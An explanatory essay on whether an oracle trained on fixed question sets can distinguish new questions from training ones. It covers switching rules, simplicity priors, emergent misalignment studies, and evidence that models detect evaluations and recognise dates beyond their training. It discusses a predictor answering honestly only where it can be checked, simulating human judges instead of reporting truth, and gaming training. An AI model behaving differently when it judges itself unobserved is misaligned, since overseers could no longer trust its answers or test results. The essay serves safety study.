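# Whether telling new questions from familiar ones defeats an oracle trained on a fixed set of questions

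## Oracles, fixed datasets and three kinds of held-out question

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that people use only to answer questions. Developers would usually build one with supervised learning: they would collect questions with known answers, fit a function that maps questions to answers, and then use that function, called the predictor, on questions whose answers they do not have. The objection to this plan is that the predictor may be able to tell the new questions from the ones in its training set. If it can, its training does not force it to answer both kinds by the same rule, so good answers to the training questions do not guarantee good answers to the new ones.

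How much this matters depends on whether anybody can check the new answers, and when.

### Why people want an oracle

Oracles are appealing because they restrict what a possibly dangerous system can do. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe an oracle as a design that leaves such a system no action besides answering questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* makes a political argument for oracles. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into an autonomous AI, but they would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. On this view, a safe oracle takes far less specification than a safe autonomous AI, though the paper offers this as a rule of thumb and warns against taking it too literally.

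An oracle can cause harm because people act on what it tells them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that even a predictor whose only aim is accuracy can change the outcome it predicts, simply because somebody reads the prediction.

That worry is why some designers want the dataset to be fixed. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose Scientist AI, a system whose predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of data. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the design, says in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that the system is intended to block harmful actions by other AI systems and to suggest hypotheses to scientists. The designers forbid any training signal that depends on the real-world effects of the predictor's answers, since such a signal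 could teach it to steer events. They may add effects they observe later to a larger dataset for another training run, but never feed them back into the current one.

The drawback of this safety feature is that the predictor's response to a new question depends entirely on old data and on how the developers fitted the predictor to it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network's quick judgments can be "brittle out of distribution", that is, on questions unlike those in the dataset. In their own design, users' questions differ visibly from most of the dataset. The dataset separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and outside mathematics and formal science most of its entries take the first form, while users ask about the second. To address this, they propose making the system estimate, during training, whether each claim it meets is true. They assume that this training will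 carry over to fields with few directly verified facts, and they say the assumption needs empirical testing.

### What a test score measures

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on supervised learning as a means of controlling AI, divides the ordinary workflow into collecting and labeling data, training a system, and deploying it. It also names two familiar ways this workflow can fail. The world may change, making the training data less relevant, or the data may contain spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training set but not elsewhere.

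Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, encountered the second problem when they made forecasting questions from news articles. Some questions contained hints to their answers. Training on questions with the hints left in made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for hints.

Forecasting also provides a running example. Suppose a government department has a training set, D, of 10,000 yes-or-no questions about events between 2016 and 2025, each with its recorded outcome. It wants answers to a set, D\*, of 1,000 new questions about 2027 to 2030, and will base its plans on those answers.

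The department's engineers would not fit the predictor on all of D. They would set aside, say, 2,000 questions at random as a test set, fit the predictor on the other 8,000, and count its mistakes on the 2,000. The count is informative because the test questions and any further questions from the same pool are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed): each is a separate draw from one and the same distribution. Call that distribution P. The true error of a predictor f is the probability that f gets a question drawn from P wrong. If m is the number of test questions, a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, bounds the chance that the test misleads by more than a margin ε:

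Probability( |test error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²)

With 2,000 test questions and 95% confidence, ε is about three percentage points. A predictor that gets 80% of the test questions right would therefore get between 77% and 83% right on an endless supply of questions from the same pool. The engineers don't need to know anything about how the predictor works, as long as they draw the test questions at random and don't use them to fit it.

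The guarantee applies only to P. The questions in D\* come from a different distribution, P\*, and this difference is called distribution shift. The mix of questions may change, with more about one country and fewer about another, or the right answer to the same question may change, as it does for "Is inflation above 3%?" A question is out-of-distribution if it is of a kind that P would almost never produce. All 1,000 new questions in the example are out-of-distribution in at least one respect, because they concern years that D does not contain.

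We can infer little about D\* from the test score. A second predictor, g, could give the same answer as f to every question about 2025 or earlier and the opposite answer to every question about a later year. The two would have identical scores on the 2,000 test questions and on two million more. If f would get 800 of the 1,000 new questions right, g would get 200.

Nobody expects ordinary training to produce g, but there are less artificial pairs. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle could learn to predict what will actually happen, or what would happen if it made no prediction. These two policies give the same answers about past events, which happened without the oracle's influence, but different answers once people start reading the oracle's predictions.

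Armstrong and O'Rourke built a simple version of this case. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, and scored it only in rounds where nobody saw the prediction. Its error fell to zero in those rounds, but stayed well above zero in rounds where investors could read the prediction, because publication changed the profits. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 once a forecast of 6 was public. They wanted this result, since an oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast has nothing to gain from manipulating its readers. Still, the experiment shows that a predictor can answer every training question correctly and err in use without any deception.

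So a test score on D gives no information about D\* without a further premise about how the two sets are related, or about which of the many predictors that fit D the training method tends to find.

### Three meanings of "held out"

Researchers call a question held out when they withhold its answer from the predictor. The term covers three situations, and the strength of the objection differs in each.

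**Withheld at random.** The 2,000 test questions are of this kind. One might be: "Did the central bank raise interest rates in March 2019?" Here the objection has almost no force against average performance. A predictor might well recognise the 8,000 questions it has already met, and answer those from memory. It would then do badly on the 2,000, and the engineers would see it. What it cannot do better than chance is separate the 2,000 from further questions out of the same pool, since only a random draw divides them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends a check on this principle for questions that people could solve themselves, given time: pick perhaps a thousand answers at random, after the oracle has given them, and test those exhaustively. (Counterfactual oversight and Armstrong's "erasure" build the same idea into training.)

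But with forecasting questions, the answer to one can reveal the answer to another from the same period, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out. For example, someone who knows who won an election knows a good deal about who won the primaries. A random split of D will often put the election among the 8,000 and the primary among the 2,000. The resulting score is accurate for the pool, where most questions have related questions with known answers, but it overstates how well the predictor would do on questions from 2028, which have none.

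**Different from D, but checkable later.** "Will unemployment be above 6% in December 2027?" is a question from D\* that nobody can answer today but anyone can check in early 2028. Researchers do not always have to wait to test a predictor on such questions. A language model's weights do not change after training, so, as Chandak and colleagues explain, any event after the last date in its training data is effectively in the future for the model. Testing on such events is called backtesting. Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 52,183 questions about events up to April 2025 and tested it on questions from May to August 2025, taken from different news outlets so that the model could not benefit from the habits of particular newspapers.

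In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a more recent case with a D and a D\* of modest size. They trained a language model on 1,028 events from a prediction market, with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026, and tested it on 230 events from March to May 2026. The best version picked the right outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training. Its Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened (lower is better), fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading the probability evenly over all outcomes scores 0.771, so the model was barely better than that before training, and most of its final advantage came from training on past questions.

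This is evidence against a strong form of the objection, on which good answers should disappear as soon as the questions are new. It does not supply the missing guarantee, because the test events came at most three months after the training period and the model could search news published up to the date of each forecast. A model asked in 2026 about 2030 would not have this help. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* makes a similar point about training, that ordering the questions by date still does not reproduce the task of predicting events further ahead. For questions that can be checked later, the objection therefore describes a real but detectable risk. If the department's predictor is really g, the first results from 2027 will reveal it, though by then the department may have acted on its answers for a year.

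**People can never check the answers to some questions.** Suppose the department carries out a tax reform in 2027 and then asks whether unemployment in 2030 would have been lower without it. No one will ever observe the history in which the reform didn't happen.

Whether a question belongs to this class depends partly on what people are willing to do. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. An oracle that learns from scored answers can learn to answer this usefully only if somebody tries the treatment in the cases that count for the score. Without the trial, nobody can check the answer. They also consider asking which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. If the funder pays only for the recommended project, there is nothing to compare it with. They suggest also funding a second project, picked at random, and rewarding the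 oracle for the difference between the two. Somebody can then score the answer later, at the price of a second grant.

A long wait for the answer can have the same effect as the lack of a trial. *A Safer Oracle Setup?*, a forum post that its author has since disowned, contains an early written version of the objection. The post proposed training an oracle on questions such as what people in 2018 might say people in 1950 could best have done to improve their wellbeing, then asking it what people in 2100 might say about 2018. Somebody could in principle check the second answer in 2100, which would be too late for anyone who has to decide now. The two questions differ only in their dates, but a commenter noted that one can answer the first by summarising existing medicine and social science, while the second requires extrapolation. The author came to suspect that a useful answer can be expected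 only if no program as short as the predictor can tell the training questions from the new ones.

The objection is strongest for questions whose answers nobody can check. A backtest can catch a predictor that fails on next year's events, but no test score, now or later, can distinguish f from g on the tax question, or a predictor that reports what is true from one that reports what a human judge would accept. Bengio and colleagues make a weaker claim for their own design on such questions. For observable statements, they argue that with enough computation the predictor's estimates converge on the probabilities that the data support. For unobservable statements, they claim only that the predictor can correctly judge whether the probability that the data support lies inside or outside a given range. Both claims are about what the dataset supports, and they treat separately the question of whether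 a finite dataset contains enough to recognise the hazards that matter.

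## The argument from a question classifier, premise by premise

It is logically possible for two predictors to agree on all of D and disagree on every later question. The argument from a question classifier goes further by describing how a trained predictor could come to treat new questions differently. It depends on four premises, some much safer than others.

### The switching rule

Start with a plain rule f, the predictor that the engineers hope for, which answers old and new questions in the same way and reasonably well. Add a question classifier c, a function that takes a question x and returns either "familiar" or "new". Then add another rule for answering, g. (From here on, g means only the rule for questions that c labels new, not a whole predictor.) The switching rule f′ combines the three:

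f′(x) = f(x) if c(x) = "familiar"

f′(x) = g(x) otherwise

In the forecasting example, c could check whether the question mentions a year after 2025. The rule g could be "reverse f's answer", "always answer no", or "give the answer that the department would like best". With any of these rules, f′ and f give the same answers to all 10,000 questions in D, including the 2,000 that the engineers set aside for testing.

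The classifier doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose c wrongly labels 20 test questions, or 1%, as new, and g gets ten of them wrong that f would have gotten right. The test score then drops by half a percentage point, well within the three-point margin of error.

### The four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Training constrains the predictor's answers only on D.
2. A good classifier c is within the predictor's means.
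3. Training does not disfavour f′ against f.
4. On D\*, g gives worse answers than f.

Therefore, success on D does not establish success on D\*.

**Premise 1** is nearly true by definition. Supervised training lowers the loss, a measure of error that the developers compute only from D. Many functions can fit the same training data, as a small experiment in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) illustrates. The experiment trained neural networks on functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven binary digits. With 64 strings in the training set, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit it perfectly, and only one of them is right about all of the other 64. In the forecasting example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer the 1,000 new questions, all compatible with a perfect record on D.

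Fitting D also changes a network's answers to other questions, because the same weights produce all of them. But the loss does not measure whether those changes are improvements. Premise 3 covers which changes the training method tends to make.

**Premise 2** is empirical, and its plausibility depends on the kind of held-out question. For questions withheld at random, it fails in the sense relevant to the argument, because the 2,000 test questions would expose a predictor that used g on every new question. A predictor can recognise later-checkable questions about 2027 to 2030 by the year, and an uncheckable question such as "Would unemployment have been lower without the reform?" by its wording. Researchers have also measured how well trained models separate familiar questions from new ones when the cue is less obvious.

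**Premise 3** is also empirical, and most of the disagreement is about it. If training makes f′ much less likely than f, the engineers have good reason to expect f, even though f′ remains possible.

**Premise 4** is a claim about the world, though it looks like a stipulation, since nothing in the construction makes g bad. For example, if the statistics office changes its definition of unemployment in 2027, a predictor that switches to a rule for the new definition will do better than one that keeps using the old rule. The results will settle whether the premise is true for questions that can be checked later. For questions that can't be checked, any argument for or against it has to rely on what people know about how the predictor came to have g.

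The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that a trained predictor *will* switch. Premise 1 and the existence of a worse rule that fits D are enough to show that success on D doesn't logically guarantee success on D\*. Premises 2 and 3 turn failure on D\* from a logical possibility into something an engineer should worry about.

### A switch needs no explicit classifier

Showing that no part of a predictor sorts questions into familiar and new would not help defend it. Suppose any two rules agree on all of D and differ on all of D\*, and let c(x) be "new" whenever their answers differ. Then c separates the two sets perfectly, although nobody built it. If the rules differ on only 300 of the 1,000 new questions, c labels those 300 as new and mislabels nothing in D, which is still far better than chance. A predictor that has learned the worse of the two rules gives the same answers as one that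 sorts the questions first.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, use the same fact to prove a reassuring theorem about random training sets. A large pool of questions consists of a training set and test questions. Someone who has the correct rule, the learner's chosen rule, and a list of the test questions on which the two rules agree can work out which questions were in the training set. They are the questions on which the rules agree that are not on the list.

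Suppose that coin tosses decided which questions went into the training set. A long record of coin tosses has no short description, so if both rules are short, the list must contain nearly all the information about the tosses. This is possible only if the rules agree on nearly all the test questions. Lattimore and Hutter's bound on the share of wrong answers is roughly 2K/m, where K is the number of bits needed to describe the correct rule and m is the number of training questions, chosen at random as a small share of a large pool. With a 500-bit rule and 10,000 training questions from a pool of a million, the bound is about 10%, or somewhat more with the theorem's additive constants included.

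The theorem applies to a learner that always picks the simplest rule that fits, which no computer can do exactly. It also requires the training questions to be drawn at random. If the training set is instead "everything up to 2025", it has a very short description, so two short rules can agree on all of it and disagree on everything afterwards.

But a predictor that can tell the questions apart may still reason about them in the same way. For example, a predictor must take account of the year to forecast inflation, since inflation differed between 2019 and 2023. It therefore has everything it needs to compute c, but it could apply the same reasoning to 2028 as it did to 2019. So finding that a model can separate D from D\* is evidence for premise 2, but not yet for a switch.

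### Three causes of worse answers

Suppose the department's predictor gets 80% of the test questions right but only 60% of the questions about 2027. Three different things could explain the drop.

The predictor may simply have failed to extrapolate. It applied the patterns it had learned from 2016 to 2025, but a war or a new monetary policy made them unreliable. A careful human forecaster with the same information might have done no better.

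Alternatively, the predictor may follow one uniform rule that happens to give right answers on D and wrong ones on D\*. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the questions are the sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and the correct answer is always the string's first digit. A learner sees the answers for the first eight strings, all of which begin with 0. The simplest rule that fits is probably "always answer 0", which is wrong on all of the other eight. This rule does not depend on whether a string is familiar. If the training strings had been chosen by coin tosses, the simplest fitting rule would very likely have been the correct one.

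Oracles can have the same problem. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* contrasts an oracle that aims only to make its current prediction accurate with one that also considers how this prediction will affect its other predictions. Historical data fit both oracles here too.

The remaining explanation is a real switch, in which the predictor applies f to questions it classifies as familiar and g to the rest. For example, it might forecast as well as it can for dates its developers can check, and give its readers welcome news about later dates.

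A uniform rule and a switch can produce the same answers. For example, "always answer 0" is the same function as "answer with the first digit if it is 0, and otherwise answer 0". But the predictor computes the answer differently in each case, and this affects what the engineers should do. One more training string that begins with 1 would eliminate "always answer 0". A predictor with a real switch could learn the correct answer to that string, classify it as familiar, and keep using g for everything else.

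Engineers who suspect a switch based on dates could take questions from 2024, whose answers they know, and change the dates to 2028 throughout the questions and their background material. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the predictor treats late dates differently. But this test can only find switches that depend on cues the engineers have thought of.

### The simplicity reply, in numbers

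The usual reply to premise 3 is that training favours simple rules, and a switch makes a rule more complicated. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* reports a related hope among machine learning researchers. Over seven years of talking to them about alignment, its author found that a large fraction of the optimists expected sufficiently smart models to generalise as intended, by honestly reporting what they believe.

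We can put numbers on the reply. Write each rule as a computer program, and give a rule of length k bits a prior weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so that each extra bit halves its weight. Suppose that f takes k bits and the switch adds 20. Ten bits are enough to pick one year out of 1,024, and another ten might encode "if the question is about a later year, reverse the answer". Then:

weight of f′ / weight of f = 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁰⁾ / 2⁻ᵏ = 2⁻²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

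The switching rule starts out about a million times less likely than the plain one. Training doesn't change this ratio, however many questions D contains, because both rules fit D perfectly and Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor.

This is a strong reply to any *particular* switching rule. There are two rejoinders to it.

**Many switching rules add up.** There could be one switch for 2026, another for 2027 and another for questions about France, each with its own g. Up to 2²⁰ switches can have a 20-bit description. If each description gave a distinct harmful rule, their combined weight would equal that of f, and the odds in favor of f would fall from a million to one to even. In practice, many bit strings would describe nothing useful, and many switches would change only a few answers. But a million-to-one advantage over each rival is not enough to show that f outweighs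 all of them together.

Mingard and colleagues observed this effect in their networks. They drew random weights 100 million times and counted how often each function came up, which gave them the network's prior over functions before training. In a network with a standard setting, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity as measured by a compression algorithm. The number of functions grows as 2ᴷ, which roughly cancelled that fall, so simple functions as a group kept a fair share of the probability. When the researchers drew the weights from a much wider distribution, the bias toward simplicity weakened. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times likelier than the average function, but this advantage was too small, because complex functions were so numerous that the network mostly produced those. After training, this network did significantly worse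 on simple targets than the standard one.

**A rival rule that applies to every question wins without any switch if it is shorter than the honest rule.** In the string example, "always answer 0" beats "answer with the first digit" because it is simpler. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* gives illustrative numbers for a much larger system, a predictor whose model of the world takes a trillion bits to specify. To answer honestly, the predictor must translate that model into ordinary language, which might take another 10,000 bits. Human simulation (answering as a human judge would, right or wrong) might take only 1,000, because the world model already includes people and the predictor only has to look up what they would say.

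Both rules need the same trillion bits, so these cancel. The remaining difference of 9,000 bits makes human simulation 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely. These figures are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they show that a preference for simplicity can count against honest answering just as easily as against a switch. The predictor in this example doesn't need c and treats every question the same way.

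I.i.d. testing gives no protection here if the human judges are right about every question in D. The problem is worse if they are sometimes wrong, because simulating the judges then fits the recorded answers better than answering honestly does.

### How close real training comes to this prior

Training a neural network seems to share some of the preference for short programs, though it doesn't literally weigh programs by their length. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that the map from a network's weights to the function it computes favours simple functions because the map is nonlinear and simple to describe. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned higher probability to simpler number sequences, and that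 larger versions did so more strongly. Untrained language models with random weights also showed a preference for simplicity.

Still, this does not justify taking the figure of a million to one at face value. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and a gap of 20 bits is small compared with the difference that the choice of language can make. Lattimore and Hutter put the machine-dependent constants in their theorems at around 100 to 500. A trained network also has its own "language". If it already computes whether a date lies beyond its training data for some other purpose, a switch that uses the result may add very little length.

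Work on emergent misalignment gives some direct evidence about whether language models tend to learn uniform rules rather than conditional ones. Researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) on harmful answers in one narrow area, and the model then gives harmful answers in unrelated areas as well. The training set fits both a uniform rule, which is to give harmful answers everywhere, and a conditional rule, which is to give harmful answers in that area and ordinary ones elsewhere.

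*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the switch, but that the uniform rule is, in the abstract's words, more stable and more efficient. According to the researchers' summary, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the uniform rule reached a lower loss on the training set and held up better when they perturbed it. They had kept a model on the narrow rule with KL regularisation, a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model went back to the uniform rule.

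Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for other outcomes. They found no strong runs in which the model behaved better in other areas at a similar or lower training loss.

This counts against premise 3, at least for switches between subject areas. One possible reason, according to a commenter on the researchers' summary, is that a general change in a model's "personality" is easier to learn than an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only after a password. The commenter adds that some personalities are conditional. For example, a model that has learned to game its training might cheat on hard problems and behave well on easy ones.

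However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is brittle. A few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely an artefact of response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. If such a superficial property of the data can change what happens, it is hard to infer a general preference from the result. The uniform rule in these experiments is also the harmful one, so a preference for uniform rules does not guarantee good answers.

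### Why D cannot select its own extrapolation

The simplicity reply relies on a preference that the learner had before it saw the training questions. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner needs such a preference.

Lattimore and Hutter present a version in which every possible assignment of answers to questions is equally likely. The answers in D then carry no information about any other answer, so every learning method gets half of all new yes-or-no questions right on average. Averaged over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways the department's 1,000 new questions could turn out, the best forecasting system and a coin would both get 500 right. Lattimore and Hutter note that, on the same assumption, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

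Few people would accept that assumption about the real world. Goldblum and colleagues show that real datasets are far more compressible than random ones, and argue that neural networks do well because they, like real data, are biased towards simplicity. The researchers trained image-recognition networks on tabular data, such as records of airline delays, arranged as images, and could still prove that the networks would generalise. So the theorems don't show that learning is hopeless, or that the department's predictor will fail in 2028.

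They do show that the information that selects one extrapolation over another must come from outside D. It can come from the network's design, the training method, data used in earlier training, or the engineers' knowledge of the subject. A general preference for simplicity is one such source, but it may not be enough. Lattimore and Hutter prove that it gives some advantage over chance, but they call that result "extremely weak" and doubt that even the best algorithm would perform well without good training data.

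A modern language model gets much of this information before training on D, from the text used in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this in their models. They recorded a model's internal activity on the evaluation questions before the narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from it how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards.

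## Can trained models tell new questions from familiar ones?

Trained models can usually tell new questions from familiar ones when the new ones come from a later period or a different source, but mostly cannot when the two sets were split at random. So premise 2, that the predictor can learn a good question classifier, holds for most of the questions people would want to ask an oracle. Most of the evidence comes from research on other subjects (outdated knowledge, the realism of safety tests, and privacy).

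### AUC and probes

Researchers usually report how well a classifier separates two sets as an AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). If a classifier scores each question by how new it looks, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen new question scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

A crude classifier could flag any question that mentions a year after 2025. Suppose 600 of the department's 1,000 new questions mention such a year, but the other 400 (such as "Will the prime minister resign before the next election?") and all the questions in D don't. The 600 score higher than every familiar question and the 400 tie with the familiar ones, so the AUC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

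That classifier reads only the question, but researchers can also look inside the model. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on those activations. For example, in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), researchers averaged a model's activations over prompts from tests and subtracted the average over prompts from real use. The difference is a direction, and the further a new prompt's activations lie along it, the more the prompt resembles a test.

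A high AUC for a probe shows that the activations carry the distinction in a form that later layers could easily use, but not that the model does use it. It can also be unclear what distinction the probe has found, because a probe trained to separate two sets of texts will use anything that separates them, including topic and style (Braun 2026, *Excess Separability*). *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* therefore compared its probes with simple classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its special tokens.

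### Separation by date

If a question mentions 2028, a predictor can easily classify it as new. Models also contain some information about where their training data ends, which could help them classify questions that don't mention such a year.

Some of this evidence is a few years old. *Dated Data* (2024) measured how well several models predicted newspaper text from different months. Their predictions got worse from early 2020, the date of the last web crawl in their training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used the verb tenses a model predicts after phrases like "In 2021 there" to infer which year it treats as the present. After developers fine-tuned OLMo2-1B, a small open model, to follow instructions, that year was 2023, when its training data ends.

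Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, looked for a similar signal in activations. They wrote 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year, and put them to six models whose training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024. For each model, they trained a probe to pick out the facts that had changed since the model's training data ended.

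The first probes had AUCs of at least 0.94, but they relied partly on the year in the question, since changed facts came up mostly in questions about recent years. When the researchers used only questions about years after the training data ended, the AUCs fell to between 0.83 and 0.95. No fact appeared in both the probe's training set and its test set.

They then gave the same questions to pairs of models, one that finished training before the fact changed and one that finished after. In twelve such pairs, the probe's score was higher for the earlier model with a probability of 0.975 to 0.998. Because the questions were identical, the difference must come from the models. A model cannot have learned about a change that happened after its training, so the probe presumably detects something related, such as a lack of stored information about that period.

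A difficulty with all such studies is that old and new facts differ in many ways at once. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, avoided this by creating the difference themselves. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced the names with random strings, and divided the people into six similar groups. Then they fine-tuned a small language model on one group after another. A probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people the probe had not been trained on. The average activations for people who were not in the model's training data were also clearly separate from the rest. When the researchers mixed all six groups from the start, the probe's accuracy was 50%, the same as chance.

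The signal was also hard to remove. After 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order, the probe still got about 63% right. With some extra training, the model could identify which stage an unfamiliar name came from with about 80% accuracy.

This matters for the department because a question about a minister who first enters politics in 2028 contains a name that was not in the predictor's training data. Removing the dates from D\* would leave that cue in place. The boundary between old and new questions is not perfectly sharp, though. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models often have several partial cut-offs from different phases of training, so a question about the last months before the official cut-off may look familiar in one respect and new in another.

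Separation by date mainly concerns questions that people can check later and uncheckable questions about the future. It would not identify an uncheckable question about the past, such as "Would unemployment in 2019 have been lower without the tax cut?" The wording of that question still shows that it is not from D, since D contains only recorded outcomes.

### Separation of tests from real use

Developers test a system on questions they have prepared, and users later ask their own. If the two sets of questions look different, a model may be able to tell them apart even when they concern the same years. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

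Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked models whether each transcript came from a test, using up to five wordings that had worked well for the given model on a small sample. Across 12 models, the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model did best within each of the three commercial families, so later models may well do better. For comparison, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) cites an earlier measurement of about 0.83 for the best models and an upper bound of about 0.92 for people.

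Models probably do some of this by recognizing style. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts depended on which model wrote the replies. All the models they tested rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than other systems' transcripts. Replacing the last few messages with new ones from a different model didn't remove the effect.

They also treat their figures as an upper bound on how well models spot tests unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one spontaneously. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

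Developers have published some figures on how often models show signs of recognising a test without being asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a developer's 2026 report of internal representations consistent with recognising a test in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks. The figure was 16% for a test of destructive coding and under 1% for real Claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to share. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the developer's report on the model), the model mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Li and colleagues warn that such remarks give only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it.

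Probes find the distinction in many models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that, across 35 models, the best probe typically read a layer slightly before the middle of the network, so many later layers could use the information. However, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* questions whether such probes detect tests themselves or only the standard layout of benchmark questions.

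Tests that use real data are harder for models to spot. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method that takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has the model under test write the next reply. Models show signs of thinking they are being tested about as often in these tests as in ordinary use. A test's surroundings can also reveal that it is a test. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute collected its own staff's coding sessions to separate the cues in a task from the cues in the simulated environment.

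The department should take the same care with the 2,000 questions it withheld at random. The questions don't differ from others in the pool, but if the engineers submit them in a batch with a special header while officials type theirs into a form, the predictor could use that difference to tell the two groups apart.

### Recognising single training questions

A predictor might also recognise the exact questions it was trained on. Privacy researchers study this as membership inference, where they try to work out whether a given text was in a model's training set.

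The usual methods rely on the model's loss, which tends to be lower on text it has already seen. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five of these methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text with an official test set from the same sources. Except on computer code, no method reached an AUC of 0.6. The best result on Wikipedia articles was 0.579, from a method that subtracts a second model's loss to allow for texts that are easy for any model to predict.

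Duan and colleagues give two explanations. Developers usually train large models on an enormous collection of text in roughly a single pass, so any one text leaves little trace. Test texts also overlap with training texts. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia article from the test set also appeared in the training set.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether better methods would succeed. They trained over 4,000 models on random subsets of a dataset to learn how including a text in training changes its loss. Even with 128 such models for comparison, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. Repetition raised the AUC from 0.620 for a small model trained once on all the data to 0.744 for one trained twice on half of it.

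Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models, but only when the researcher can combine evidence from many documents. A predictor that receives one question at a time doesn't have this advantage.

Braun used a probe with controls for surface differences to look for a trace of familiarity in activations, and found none on four well-matched splits of the Pile. This seems to conflict with the result from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but their model had trained on several facts about each person, most often five times over. Braun's null result is also weak evidence, because the method's central correction was noisier than the test allowed for. Braun leaves open whether language models carry a general signal of familiarity.

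The department's predictor would probably go through its 8,000 training questions several times, so it may well recognise them. But the 2,000 test questions would still show whether it relied on this memory.

### Two pools are easy to separate without the model

Duan and colleagues ran another experiment that is more relevant to the objection. They kept the model and methods the same but replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the training articles. The best AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

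The later articles were different, sharing only about 14% of their seven-word sequences with the training set; the model's memory had not improved. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested how well such differences work on their own, using "blind" classifiers that see only the texts and not the model. These classifiers beat the best published methods on all eight datasets tested.

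One of the datasets, WikiMIA, consists of Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, which the models had trained on, and pages about events from 2023 or later, which they had not. At a threshold that wrongly labelled 5% of the new pages as training data, the best published method identified 43% of the training pages. A rule based only on dates identified 52%, and a classifier based on word counts identified 95%.

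Attempts to match the two sets by hand did not solve the problem. Another team had compared books that Project Gutenberg, an online library, added before and after February 2019, keeping only those first published between 1850 and 1910. The blind classifier still identified 55% of the training books at a false alarm rate of 1%, compared with 19% for the published method. One of its cues was a change from ".htm" to ".html" in the links in the library's preface. When Das and colleagues removed the preface and used only the text of the books, the classifier identified 17%.

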